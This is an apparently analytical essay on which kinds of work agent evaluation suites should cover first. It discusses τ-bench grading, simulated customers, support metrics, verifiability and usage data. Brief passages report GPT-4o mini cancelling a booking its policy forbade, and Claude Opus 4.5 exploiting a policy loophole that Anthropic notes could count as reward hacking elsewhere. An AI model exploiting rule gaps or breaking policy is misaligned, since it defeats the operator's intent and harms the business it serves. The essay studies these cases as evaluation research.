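Heterogeneous work often calls for judgement, so the two are easily confused. The sociologist Charles Perrow separated them in a 1967 article in the *American Sociological Review*, which proposed comparing organisations by their "technology". Talking About Organizations' *Comparative Analysis of Organizations* explains that he meant the work itself as well as the systems for doing it. Perrow asked how many exceptions workers meet, and whether they have a known method for resolving them.

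This gives four types of work, which Perrow called routine, engineering, craft and nonroutine. His industrial examples were steel mills for routine work, heavy machinery for engineering, specialty glass for craft and aerospace for nonroutine work. The work that agents do fits in roughly like this:

| | Few exceptions | Many exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Known method for resolving them** | Support for orders and refunds (routine) | Tax filing (engineering) |
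| **No known method** | Screening résumés for one recruiting team (craft) | Legal advice on unsettled questions; software design (nonroutine) |

Support goes in the first cell because most requests concern a few subjects and the shop has a policy for each. Anthropic says a typical support suite covers refunds, cancellations and escalations. Tax filing has far more exceptions, such as a client who moved out of her home two years before selling it, but an adviser can usually work out the answer from published rules. Business travel belongs with tax filing, although people would ordinarily call it routine.

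Legal advice is harder to classify because it includes both kinds of work. Answering a question about a standard lease is homogeneous work, like tax filing, because there is a known method. Advising a client on whether to settle a lawsuit without close precedents is heterogeneous, because no procedure can supply the answer. Software design is also heterogeneous, since two products rarely involve the same problem and engineers can't look up what to build.

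Résumé screening shows most clearly that judgement and variety are different. The team makes the same decision about the same sort of document every time, yet it may be unable to explain how it decides. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 6*, a set of course notes on Perrow, makes a similar point with a quiz about Jennifer, a new manager who says that some new situation develops every day. Her job has a lot of variety, but her description doesn't show whether she has a manual that covers every situation or has to rely on intuition.

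The number of tasks a suite needs depends mostly on how varied the work is, and the difficulty of grading them depends mostly on whether the work has a known method. A suite for résumé screening might need only 40 past applications, but two recruiters may disagree about a quarter of them, and adding more applications wouldn't settle those disagreements. An adviser can check each tax return against the law, but a tax suite might still need thousands of returns to cover the variety of cases.

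### The case for starting with homogeneous work

The clearest advantage is that fewer tasks are enough. With ten equally common kinds, 29 tasks bring the expected missed share below 5%, compared with about 5,000 in the long-tailed example. A company can write 29 tasks in a few weeks and replace them when they become too easy.

Builders can also reuse graders. In a refund suite, one program can grade every task by comparing the final database with the correct one, and only the correct database changes from task to task. Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that a professor who sets a well-scoped essay question can probably write one rubric that is easy to apply to every student's answer, but that poetry is so unbounded that it is difficult even to write an accurate rubric. A builder who needs a new rubric for each task has to pay an expert each time and check each rubric for mistakes.

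Errors repeat in homogeneous work, so fixing one helps many customers. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 cases a month. If one type makes up 10% of them, a fix for that type affects 100 cases a month. If the cases are spread evenly over 1,000 types, a fix for one type affects one case a month. IBM's system relied on this repetition by taking the known solution from a database when it recognised a frequent type of ticket with enough confidence. It searched a collection of documents for all other tickets.

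Because the common kind repeats so often, the shop can also find out sooner whether a change to how the agent handles it worked. Within a month of the change, the shop has 100 new cases, enough to tell whether the success rate has risen from 50% to 80%. For the rare kind, it would have about two dozen cases after two years, and by then it would probably be using a different model.

Homogeneity does have these advantages, but people sometimes also credit it with a benefit that comes from easy measurement. Hiremath told 1Password's hosts that customer support has only two measures people care much about: whether the agent resolved the ticket, and whether customers were at least as satisfied as they would have been with a person. For a consultant's slide deck, he said, someone has to turn an expert's preferences into a rubric. Support is therefore a convenient place to start partly because companies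 already collect its scores, which would be true even if the tickets varied widely. Good results from support agents won't by themselves show that low variety was the reason.

### Rare cases and misleading records

An average success rate weights every case equally. Suppose that 1% of the cases at a support desk are attempts to take over someone else's account, and that the agent falls for all of them but handles every other case correctly. Its success rate is 99%, but if it saves $5 on each ordinary case and loses $5,000 on each takeover, then over 1,000 cases it saves $4,950 and loses $50,000.

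A random sample of 50 tasks has a 61% chance of containing no takeover attempt, and the builder would need about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of including one. Asking the fraud team for examples and adding them deliberately takes much less work, but it only covers dangers that are already known. For unknown dangers, Böhme's methods could help estimate how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind of failure, though not how much harm that failure would do.

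Work may also look homogeneous only because of how people recorded it. A help desk might file forty different problems under "billing". In IBM's data, a problem category could consist of several fields in the ticketing system, which Mandal and colleagues joined into one label. Someone who used only the first field would have counted fewer kinds of problem in the same tickets. Customers often left out the operating system, the application or its version, so problems with different causes could look identical in the text. Records can also make work look more varied than it is, as when two departments use different names for the same fault.

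The way a suite is built can make its tasks more alike than the work they represent. Keren and colleagues argue that suites cover only a narrow set of tool combinations when their builders write a scenario first and work out the tools afterwards. They started with the tools when they built a successor to τ-bench covering airlines, retail and telecoms. Their program generated thousands of plausible tool lists, grouped similar ones, and wrote a task around a typical list from each group. The new suite more than doubled the number of different tool combinations.

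Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 82% to 94% of the tasks in the old suite, depending on the setting, but on 28% to 61% in the new one. Keren and colleagues had also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative, and added confusing records to the databases, so we can't attribute the drop to variety alone. Still, an agent's high score on the old tasks poorly predicted how it would do on other work with the same tools.

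A company can test its own records fairly cheaply. It could draw 200 past cases at random and ask two experienced workers to sort them independently by the work needed to resolve them, without looking at the existing labels. If 60 of the 200 cases are the only one of their kind in the sample, about 30% of the company's work belongs to kinds that the sample doesn't contain, even if the ticketing system has only a dozen labels. If the two workers produce very different groups, the company doesn't yet know what kinds of work it has. It would also have to repeat the exercise from time to time, because new kinds of work appear. Hiremath mentions a support agent that knows a company's products until the company releases a new feature, which brings in questions the agent has never had to answer.

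Homogeneous work may teach a team little about harder, heterogeneous work, and this is the most serious objection to treating it as a first step. A team that has built a refund suite can reuse what it learned about copying a database, simulating a customer and catching an agent that cheats. But it has had little practice in getting experts to agree on what good legal advice contains, and its database grader doesn't help with that. What the agent learns may not carry over either. In the October 2025 interview, Foody expected models to automate perhaps 50% or 75% of what experts do but to struggle with the last 25% for a very long time.

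The team may need to evaluate heterogeneous work sooner than it expects, even within its own industry. If an agent took over the frequent, well-understood tickets in IBM's data, the 20% to 25% left for people would be mostly rare problems, along with some that have no established fix, and the help desk's next suite would have to cover them. A team could prepare by setting aside ten of its first sixty tasks for one-off cases and having experts grade them by hand. Ten tasks are too few to measure performance on such cases accurately, but the team would learn early whether its experts agree on what a good answer looks like.

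## Customer support as a first industry

Support is the standard example of homogeneous work, and Mercor has tried automating its own. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* that the company's support staff already work the way he described to Cowen, training an agent instead of answering hundreds of similar tickets themselves. Hiremath's two measures, resolved tickets and satisfied customers, are supposed to make automating support straightforward. He told 1Password's hosts that both are "very, very easy to hill-climb", meaning a developer can try small changes and keep the ones that raise the score.

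Foody gives no results for Mercor's agent. Much more evidence comes from τ-bench and its successors, which many developers use to test support agents.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

The tasks work like the refund request described earlier, with a written policy, a database and a second model playing the customer. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

OpenRouter (2026), in *τ²-Bench: Airline*, explains the grading. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to models from many providers, and it runs the airline tasks to compare them. Each task comes with a list of correct tool calls. After the conversation, the grading program makes those calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It then searches the agent's messages for any required text, such as a total. Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and the program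 multiplies them:

task score = database check × message check

In one task, the customer asks the agent to downgrade five business-class bookings to economy and to say how much that saves. GPT-4o mini made all five changes correctly but told the customer the saving was $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it scored zero.

In another task, the customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking, which the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. GPT-4o mini refused on one attempt but on another cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund. Inconsistency like this lowers an agent's pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

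In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. If it had passed every retail task with the same 61% probability, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). So it must have passed some retail tasks reliably and others rarely, even though they all involved the same shop, policy and tools.

### From telecoms to banking

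*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecoms support, where both the agent and the simulated customer have tools. The agent may have to talk the customer through changing a phone setting, because it can't change the setting itself. This part of the suite is now saturated. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* showed two models tied at 99.1% in November 2026.

The airline tasks no longer separate the best models very well either, although scores are lower. GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's table in November with 80.0%, and another 27 entries were within four points, or two of the 50 tasks. OpenRouter uses a fixed model to play the customer and warns that changing that model shifts the scores, so the rise from GPT-4o's 35% is only a rough measure of progress.

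Banking support is much harder for agents. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) describes a simulated bank with 698 documents covering 21 product categories. To resolve a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy across several documents, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents. Sierra, which also created τ-bench, sells support agents.

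At launch in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, so most failures came from applying the rules rather than finding them. By December, Qwen3.8 Max had reached 51.3%, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

### Wrong answer keys and a loophole

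Some of the early failures came from faulty tasks rather than from the agents. Princeton HAL, a project that compares agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* because the other 24 had known problems. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy said it couldn't cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, with help from an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic and others.

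The best agent passed 83.1% of HAL's 26 remaining tasks, so bad answer keys explain only part of the agents' trouble with airline support. But a company writing its own suite should expect similar mistakes in its answer keys. Almost half of the τ-bench airline tasks needed correcting or removing, even though the airline has a single, fixed written policy.

The loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found, mentioned earlier, is a harder case because people can reasonably disagree about the right answer. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, and the answer key required the agent to refuse the customer's request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the policy lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change their flights, so the model proposed upgrading the customer first and then moving the flights by two days. The customer would have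 paid more but got the flights he needed.

Anthropic calls this a legitimate solution, though it adds that finding clever ways around a restriction could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The airline might well object, since it may sell basic economy cheaply because those passengers can't change their plans, and the loophole removes that restriction for anyone willing to pay for an upgrade. According to the model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model stopped using such loopholes once the policy stated that it was meant to rule out every way of making a change.

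The fault therefore seems to lie mostly in the policy's wording. A person who finds a gap like this might use it for a few customers a day, but an agent could apply it to every ticket of the same kind. In homogeneous work, repetition makes a mistake easier to fix, but it also increases the damage until someone notices.

### Customers who are too polite

Models that play customers tend to be more cooperative than real customers, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". To study the difference directly, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer in τ-bench with people and keeps the agent, tasks and grader the same. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

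Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenRouter reports that these customers sometimes end a conversation before the agent has finished, or keep a stuck agent going until it reaches the 200-step limit and scores zero.

The ride-hailing company Lyft ran into the politeness problem when it built a suite modelled on τ-bench for its support agents. The conference talk *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) describes the work. Each scenario specifies what the user wants, the facts about the user's account and how the user behaves. In one scenario, the user is a loyal customer frustrated with how Lyft calculates earnings.

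Lyft first used general-purpose models to simulate users. These simulated users explained their problems patiently in complete, polite messages, and Lyft's agent passed more than 90% of the time. Real users were often frustrated before the conversation began and didn't want to explain much. Lyft then trained the user model on text its real users had written and gave the simulated users different personas, including people who demand a human immediately, people who want a refund and people who distrust AI. The agent's scores fell after this training.

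Ung and Sharma don't say how far the scores fell or how many conversations Lyft tested. The lower scores may not be more accurate, since simulated users can be ruder than real customers. Lyft could check by applying the same grader to simulated and real conversations with the same version of the agent. If the pass rates were close for each kind of request, the simulation would be a reasonable substitute.

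### How Lyft grades its agents

Lyft began with ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and natural conversation. Engineers couldn't tell what to fix when an agent got 0.5 for helpfulness, so Lyft replaced these scores with pass/fail checks on specific behaviour. If a scenario calls for a concession, a program checks that the agent made the tool call for it. A model grades how the agent explains things to users. The agent fails if it keeps explaining when it should pass the user to a person, or if it passes the user on before trying to explain.

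Sharma recommends testing the grading model against about 100 conversations that people have marked as passes or failures. The team uses roughly 20 as examples in the grader's prompt and 40 to improve the prompt, and sets aside 40 for a final check. This is a sensible minimum, but 40 conversations are too few to establish much about rare failures. If ten of the final 40 are failures and the grader catches eight, its true rate of catching failures could be from about 44% to 97%.

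Small samples can also make it hard to distinguish the small improvements involved in hill-climbing from luck, even when a measure is easy to collect. In an example from Ung and Sharma, scores of 84% and 88% on 50 conversations differ by only two conversations. With a separate sample for each version of an agent, a team would need about 1,200 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Running both versions on the same scenarios usually requires fewer conversations.

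Lyft was still building the system described in the talk. Its testing scripts were scattered across notebooks, and Ung said the process wasn't repeatable enough. Lyft does use the test results to decide whether an agent is ready to launch. Sharma suggests that people read real conversations every week or two to find new kinds of failure.

### When resolution and satisfaction mislead

Hiremath agrees that his two measures can be misleading. On 1Password's podcast, he said an agent could have a high resolution rate while rambling at customers, giving everyone a free flight or paying out $1,000 in every conversation because of a glitch.

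A less extreme case would be harder to notice. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 tickets a month and its agent resolves 80% of them. A new version resolves 88% because it offers a $25 credit to anyone who argues, and 2,000 customers do. Customer satisfaction probably rises too. The shop has paid $50,000 to resolve 800 more tickets, or $62.50 each, which is probably several times what it would have paid a person to handle each one.

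The resolution rate also depends on how the shop counts customers who stop replying. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 600 confirm that the agent solved their problem, 150 ask for a person, and 250 stop replying. If the shop counts those 250 as resolved, its rate is 85%. Some of them probably got their answer and left, so the true rate is between 60% and 85%. The shop could narrow that range by counting how many people come back with the same problem within a week, or by phoning a sample of those who stopped replying.

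Comparing satisfaction with human staff is just as tricky, because agents usually get the easier tickets. Suppose people satisfy 90% of customers with easy problems and 60% of those with hard ones, while the agent satisfies 85% of customers with easy problems. If the agent takes all the easy tickets and people take the rest, the agent appears better, at 85% to 60%, although it is worse than people at the tickets it handles. For a fair comparison, the shop would have to assign tickets of each kind at random to people or the agent. It would also need to hear from customers who don't volunteer an opinion. Anthropic's guide to evaluations warns that user feedback is sparse and comes disproportionately from people with severe problems.

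Neither average helps much with rare, serious mistakes. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's rules didn't allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800. On the day of the chat, the conversation would probably have counted as resolved, and Moffatt might have rated it highly. A grader that checked only the database would also have passed it, because the chatbot hadn't changed anything.

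### Results from real support desks

There are good measurements of AI in real support work, although the best-known study covers an assistant for human staff rather than an agent working alone. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company. The company gave them a tool that suggested replies, introducing it in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

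The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which workers hadn't seen often but which were common enough for the tool to have learned from. Gains were smaller on the most common problems because workers already knew how to handle them. This complicates the advice to start with the most common cases, at least for a company that wants to help its staff rather than replace them. The study doesn't show how often the tool would have been right without a person to reject its bad suggestions.

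In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its assistant, which answers customers directly, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that the company was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, but quality had declined even though both of Hiremath's measures had looked good from the first month.

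### How homogeneous support is

Customer support is less uniform than a list of common requests (refunds, cancellations, changes of address) suggests, because an agent that can handle a request from one customer may fail when another makes the same request. Lyft's agent did worse when the simulated users behaved more like real ones. Over the phone, Sierra found that voice agents passed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but 26% to 38% when callers had accents, interrupted or rang from noisy places. If the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it can't verify the caller and the rest of the task fails. Voice agents have improved since then, and Barres, who co-created τ²-bench, wrote in May 2026 that they had nearly caught up with text models that don't reason before answering.

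Suppose a shop has ten common requests, four types of customer and two channels, chat and phone, which makes 80 combinations. If all are equally common and each counts as a separate kind of task, a random sample of 50 tasks will miss about 53% of the work on average. If only the ten requests counted as separate kinds, it would miss 0.5%. Getting the missed share below 5% would take about 240 tasks for the 80 combinations, compared with 29 for the ten requests. This probably exaggerates the problem, because an agent that learns to calm down an angry customer who wants a refund can probably do the same for one who wants to cancel. But Ung and Sharma expect Lyft to need thousands of test examples, possibly tens of thousands, so planning on a few dozen would be a mistake.

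Support also varies widely between companies. Agents score almost perfectly at the simulated telecoms company but fail about half the tasks at the simulated bank, so one suite for all customer support would be a poor guide for either. In Perrow's terms, simple refunds are routine work, but banking support is closer to tax filing. Support is still a good first choice for a shop with a short policy and a few common requests, but a bank would need a much larger suite.

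Even the shop's suite won't stay representative for long. If a new product brings in questions that make up 8% of tickets, the existing suite will contain none of them. The shop would have to add about 28 randomly chosen new tickets to have a 90% chance of including at least one. Policy changes are harder to handle because, like changes in tax law, they make old answer keys wrong. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, every task in which a customer requests a refund between day 15 and day 30 will reward the agent for breaking the new policy. Someone has to find and correct those tasks before the policy takes effect.

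## Other rules for deciding what to test first

A shop's support desk is a good place to start if the aim is a small suite that represents most of the work. Someone with a different aim might start with work whose results are easy to check, work that costs the most in wages, work where mistakes do the most damage, or work that agents already do. Software engineering does not fit the rule of starting with homogeneous work, because developers tested and automated it before almost anything else even though it is highly varied.

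### Results that are cheap to check

Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

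Wei, an AI researcher, concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this verifier's law and lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
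5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also says a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. If so, most solved benchmarks would be easy to check even if models were improving just as fast at tasks that are hard to check. Models have also improved quickly on work that is expensive to check, such as the tasks in GDPval.

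Wei's essay is about training, but the same properties make a suite cheap to run. Ranking tasks by them would give roughly the same order as Foody's spectrum, which runs from chess and code to legal briefs and therapy. He puts ordinary computer tasks, such as planning a trip or answering email, in the middle. The goals of these tasks are often ambiguous, but once somebody has settled them, a program can check the result.

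A task's place in this order can change, because people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a maths competition and a good set of test cases for a program. A rubric does something similar for a legal memo, though it takes more work to write and the resulting grades are less reliable. A builder who ranks industries by verifiability is therefore partly ranking them by how much work it takes to make checking easy.

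When solutions are very easy to check, a developer may not need a sample of tasks. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, checks them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. That problem doesn't have to represent other geometry problems, because people want the answer itself.

A quick check may cover only part of what matters, though. Wei says that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but probably can't tell whether the site exposes private messages or could handle a million visitors.

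### Where the wages are

OpenAI chose the occupations in *GDPval* by economic value, taking large sectors first and then the digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. Wages matter because the possible savings from having an agent do part of a job depend on how much employers pay for that job.

Lower-paid work can still be a large target for testing if it employs many people. In 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the country had about 2.8 million customer service representatives, with median pay of about $43,000, and 1.7 million software developers, with median pay of about $133,000. Multiplying headcount by median pay gives total wages of roughly $120 billion a year for support and $225 billion for software.

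Choosing five occupations from each sector also changes the order. The sixth-largest digital occupation in a big sector is left out even if its workers earn more in total than those in another sector's top occupation. This gives OpenAI more variety, but its 44 occupations aren't the 44 digital occupations with the highest total wages.

On Conversations with Tyler, Foody suggested valuing a test by how much economic impact a model would have if it got a perfect score without having seen the test. Unlike wages, this measure accounts for what the test leaves out. For example, a perfect score on a suite for lawyers that omits calls and meetings would be worth less than lawyers' total pay suggests. But nobody can calculate this impact in advance, so builders use wages or working hours instead. Those measures also miss work that people would pay for if it were cheaper, such as legal advice for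 small firms that currently go without.

Builders of public benchmarks mostly haven't prioritized work by the wages paid for it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, the study of benchmark coverage mentioned earlier, compared 43 agent benchmarks with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. GPT-5 labeled each sampled task with all the fields of work and skills it involved, based on the task's instructions. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and their field labels matched GPT-5's about 91% of the time.

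Most of the benchmark examples came from computing and mathematics, although that group makes up only 7.6% of US employment according to the study, or 4% according to Anthropic (2026), a June report on how people use Claude. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and law for 0.3%, although the study classifies 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. Interpersonal skills were also largely missing.

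The study attributes this pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that builders favour work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check. This is plausible, but the study infers it from the pattern and didn't ask builders why they chose their tasks. The figure for law, about 60 examples, is also out of date because the 43 benchmarks don't include Harvey LAB, a far larger legal suite.

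### Where failure is worst

Foody told Cowen that medicine, like driverless cars, needs near-perfect results. Someone who wants to prevent the most damage would test medical tasks first, then move to work where a person can discard a bad draft.

Such a suite has to be large whether the work is varied or uniform. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure. At Foody's price of $2,000 for a legal task, those cases would cost $6 million. Medical tasks could cost more, and the agent might well fail at least one of the 3,000 cases.

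Ranking whole industries by harm is also crude, since ordinary jobs include a few dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, the same as responding to fire emergencies. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

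These ratings are rough because Claude saw each action in isolation and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. But the ratings suggest that a builder worried about harm could start with a kind of action instead of an industry. A suite that tests irreversible actions might cover payments, deletions and messages to customers, and companies in many industries could use it.

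Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute start by testing whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The harm in these cases comes from the model succeeding, rather than failing as a medical agent might. For a cyberattack, pass@k matters because an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to get in only once, whereas pass^k matters for a medical agent because every patient needs a correct answer.

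These institutes can use Wei's argument to choose which dangers to prioritize. An attacker can find out within seconds whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, while testing a new pathogen takes laboratory work. If models improve fastest at what is easy to check, they will probably become dangerous at hacking before they become dangerous at developing pathogens, so institutes should test for hacking more often. They also have good reason to keep their tasks private, since anyone could use a published grader for cyberattacks to train a model to carry them out.

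### Where agents already work

Agents that companies already use make mistakes that affect people now, and those mistakes can be turned into test tasks. Anthropic advises beginning a suite with real failures, but a company can do this only if it already has an agent to observe.

A builder who started with the tasks agents are used for most would, by most measures, start with software. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in its sample, while customer service, sales, finance and other fields each accounted for a few percent at most. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The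 Shift to Agentic AI*, found that software tasks were the most common use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, among individuals, among organisations and among OpenAI's own staff.

The ranking changes with the product, though. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions with an agent designed for office work. Software development made up 8.7% of them, compared with 33.4% for business operations and 16.4% for content creation. Legal and compliance work made up 1.3%, and customer support 0.8%. Support agents may still be common, because a company that automates its help desk would usually build a separate agent instead of having staff use Cowork.

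Anthropic warns that counting tool calls gives extra weight to long jobs, such as repeatedly editing files of code. If a software job took 20 times as many calls as any other job, software could account for half the calls but only about 5% of the jobs. Shares of conversations are less affected by this problem, and they still put software far above its share of employment. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website, and in June it put their share of Claude use at roughly 30%.

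What people use agents for can also change while somebody is building the suite. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up about 20% of users in June and were growing more than three times as fast as developers. If the number of knowledge workers grew by 30% a month and the number of other users by 10%, knowledge workers would be the majority in a little over eight months. People are also handing over longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long requests from a small sample of individual users would take an experienced person. The share of those users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

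Some work is seasonal. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A builder who looked only at data from May would underestimate how much people rely on AI for their taxes.

A bigger problem is that agents tend to spread first in the fields where developers have already trained and tested them. If everyone who builds a suite then started with the most common use, software would get yet another suite, and industries that agents serve badly would keep waiting. For the same reason, today's heavy use of coding agents can't explain why developers started with software.

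### Why software came first

Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, describe software as a field where AI's output is useful, economically important and "comparatively easy to verify". The first two also apply to management, so ease of checking probably explains more of the difference between the two fields.

Builders of coding benchmarks could grade agents with many unit tests that programmers had already written. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks that it gives the expected result. Programmers write these tests to catch later changes that break something. Law firms don't keep a comparable set of programs for checking their contracts.

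Public projects also keep their history. When a maintainer fixes a bug, the project often keeps the bug report, the code before and after the fix, and a new test that the old code fails. A builder can restore the old code, give an agent the report, and run the test on the agent's fix. *SWE-bench*, an early benchmark of this kind, has 2,294 tasks from real projects. Language models had already learned a good deal about programming from the same public code.

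These records change the economics of testing varied work, because:

cost of writing a suite = number of tasks × cost per task

Software needs far more tasks than a refund desk, but each one can be so cheap that the totals are similar. At $2,000 each, the 5,000 tasks in the earlier long-tailed example would cost $10 million, and a suite of 29 refund tasks would cost $58,000. If extracting and checking an old bug fix cost $20 (an invented figure), 5,000 of them would cost $100,000.

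The argument for starting with homogeneous work therefore assumes that a task costs about the same to create in every field. That is reasonable when comparing support with law, where somebody usually has to write each task by hand, but it was badly wrong for software. Even in software, cheap tasks don't guarantee good coverage, because public projects aren't a random sample of what programmers do and old fixes can easily end up in training data.

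Agent developers were also building for themselves. They knew what good code looked like, noticed failures while using their own tools, and wanted the tools to improve. There is some evidence for this explanation at OpenAI, which didn't limit how much AI its staff used. In January 2026, its engineers already did more than half of their AI work through Codex, measured by the amount of text it produced, while legal and recruiting staff did almost none of theirs that way. The share in departments like legal and recruiting reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, as the tools improved and the company ran training sessions.

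So access alone wasn't enough to spread agents beyond engineering. This could be because programmers had built a tool that suited programmers or because legal work is harder to check, and the data don't show which.

Law has an enormous public record of judgments and court filings but few automatic checks, and builders of agent benchmarks mostly neglected it. Developers write emails every day and would gladly hand them over, but they didn't start with email either. Competition maths is of little use in most developers' daily work, but its answers are easy to check, and it was among the first subjects that developers used for reinforcement learning. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that easy checking mattered more than public data or the developers' own needs.

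Developers tested only some software work early, mostly the kind that came with tests, such as fixing a reported bug. Deciding which product to build has no such test. Software looks much less like an exception once these are treated as separate kinds of work.

### Five kinds of work compared

The table scores each kind of work from 1 to 5 under each rule, where 5 means "test this first". The scores are illustrative guesses, informed by the evidence above but not calculated from it. "Value" means total US wages for that kind of work, and "support" means simple requests like those at the online shop.

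| Kind of work | Homogeneity | Verifiability | Value | Harm | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tax filing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bug fixing | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Legal drafting | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Product design | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Support and bug fixing rank high under most of the rules, so it isn't surprising that companies began with them. Support ranks lower on harm because most refund mistakes are small and easy to reverse. Bug fixing ranks lower on homogeneity. The rankings differ most for legal drafting, which comes first on harm but second to last on verifiability and value. A bad clause may do nothing for years and then cost a client millions, which makes it dangerous and hard to catch.

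Some scores depend heavily on definitions. Product design gets a 3 for value because relatively few people do it for a living. But ten developers at $133,000 each cost $1.33 million a year, and most of that money is wasted if they spend the year on a product nobody wants. Counting the cost of bad decisions instead of designers' wages could move product design to the top of the value column, and could also raise its score for harm.

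Support and bug fixing each total 20 points, but the totals don't mean much because the columns measure different things. Homogeneity and verifiability mostly affect what a suite costs, while value, harm and use are reasons to want one. A builder with plenty of money might sensibly choose an expensive suite for legal drafting, while a builder with $60,000 may be able to afford only one for the refund desk.

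The choice also depends on what the suite is for. A company that wants to sell an agent needs many customers with similar problems and a low risk of expensive mistakes. It has reason to put off tasks with a high score for harm, at least until the agent has done well on safer ones. Support is the natural choice if the customers are more like the shop than the bank.

To train a model, a developer needs a grader that can score a huge number of attempts cheaply and accurately. Bug fixing suits this best of the five, and its variety may help if the developer wants skills that carry over to other work. But developers have trained on bug fixing for years, so another suite may add little. By late 2026, the ordinary computer tasks in the middle of Foody's spectrum might be a better choice, since a program can check many of them and builders have covered them less thoroughly.

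Someone who wants to warn the public should give the most weight to harm and accept expensive grading. Of the tasks in the table, legal drafting fits best, though medicine or cyberattacks would be more urgent. The suite may not need to be large, because a single verified break-in is enough to show that a model can hack into a system its developer believed was secure. Showing that an agent is safe enough for hospitals, however, could take thousands of cases.

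## From code that passes tests to code a maintainer would merge

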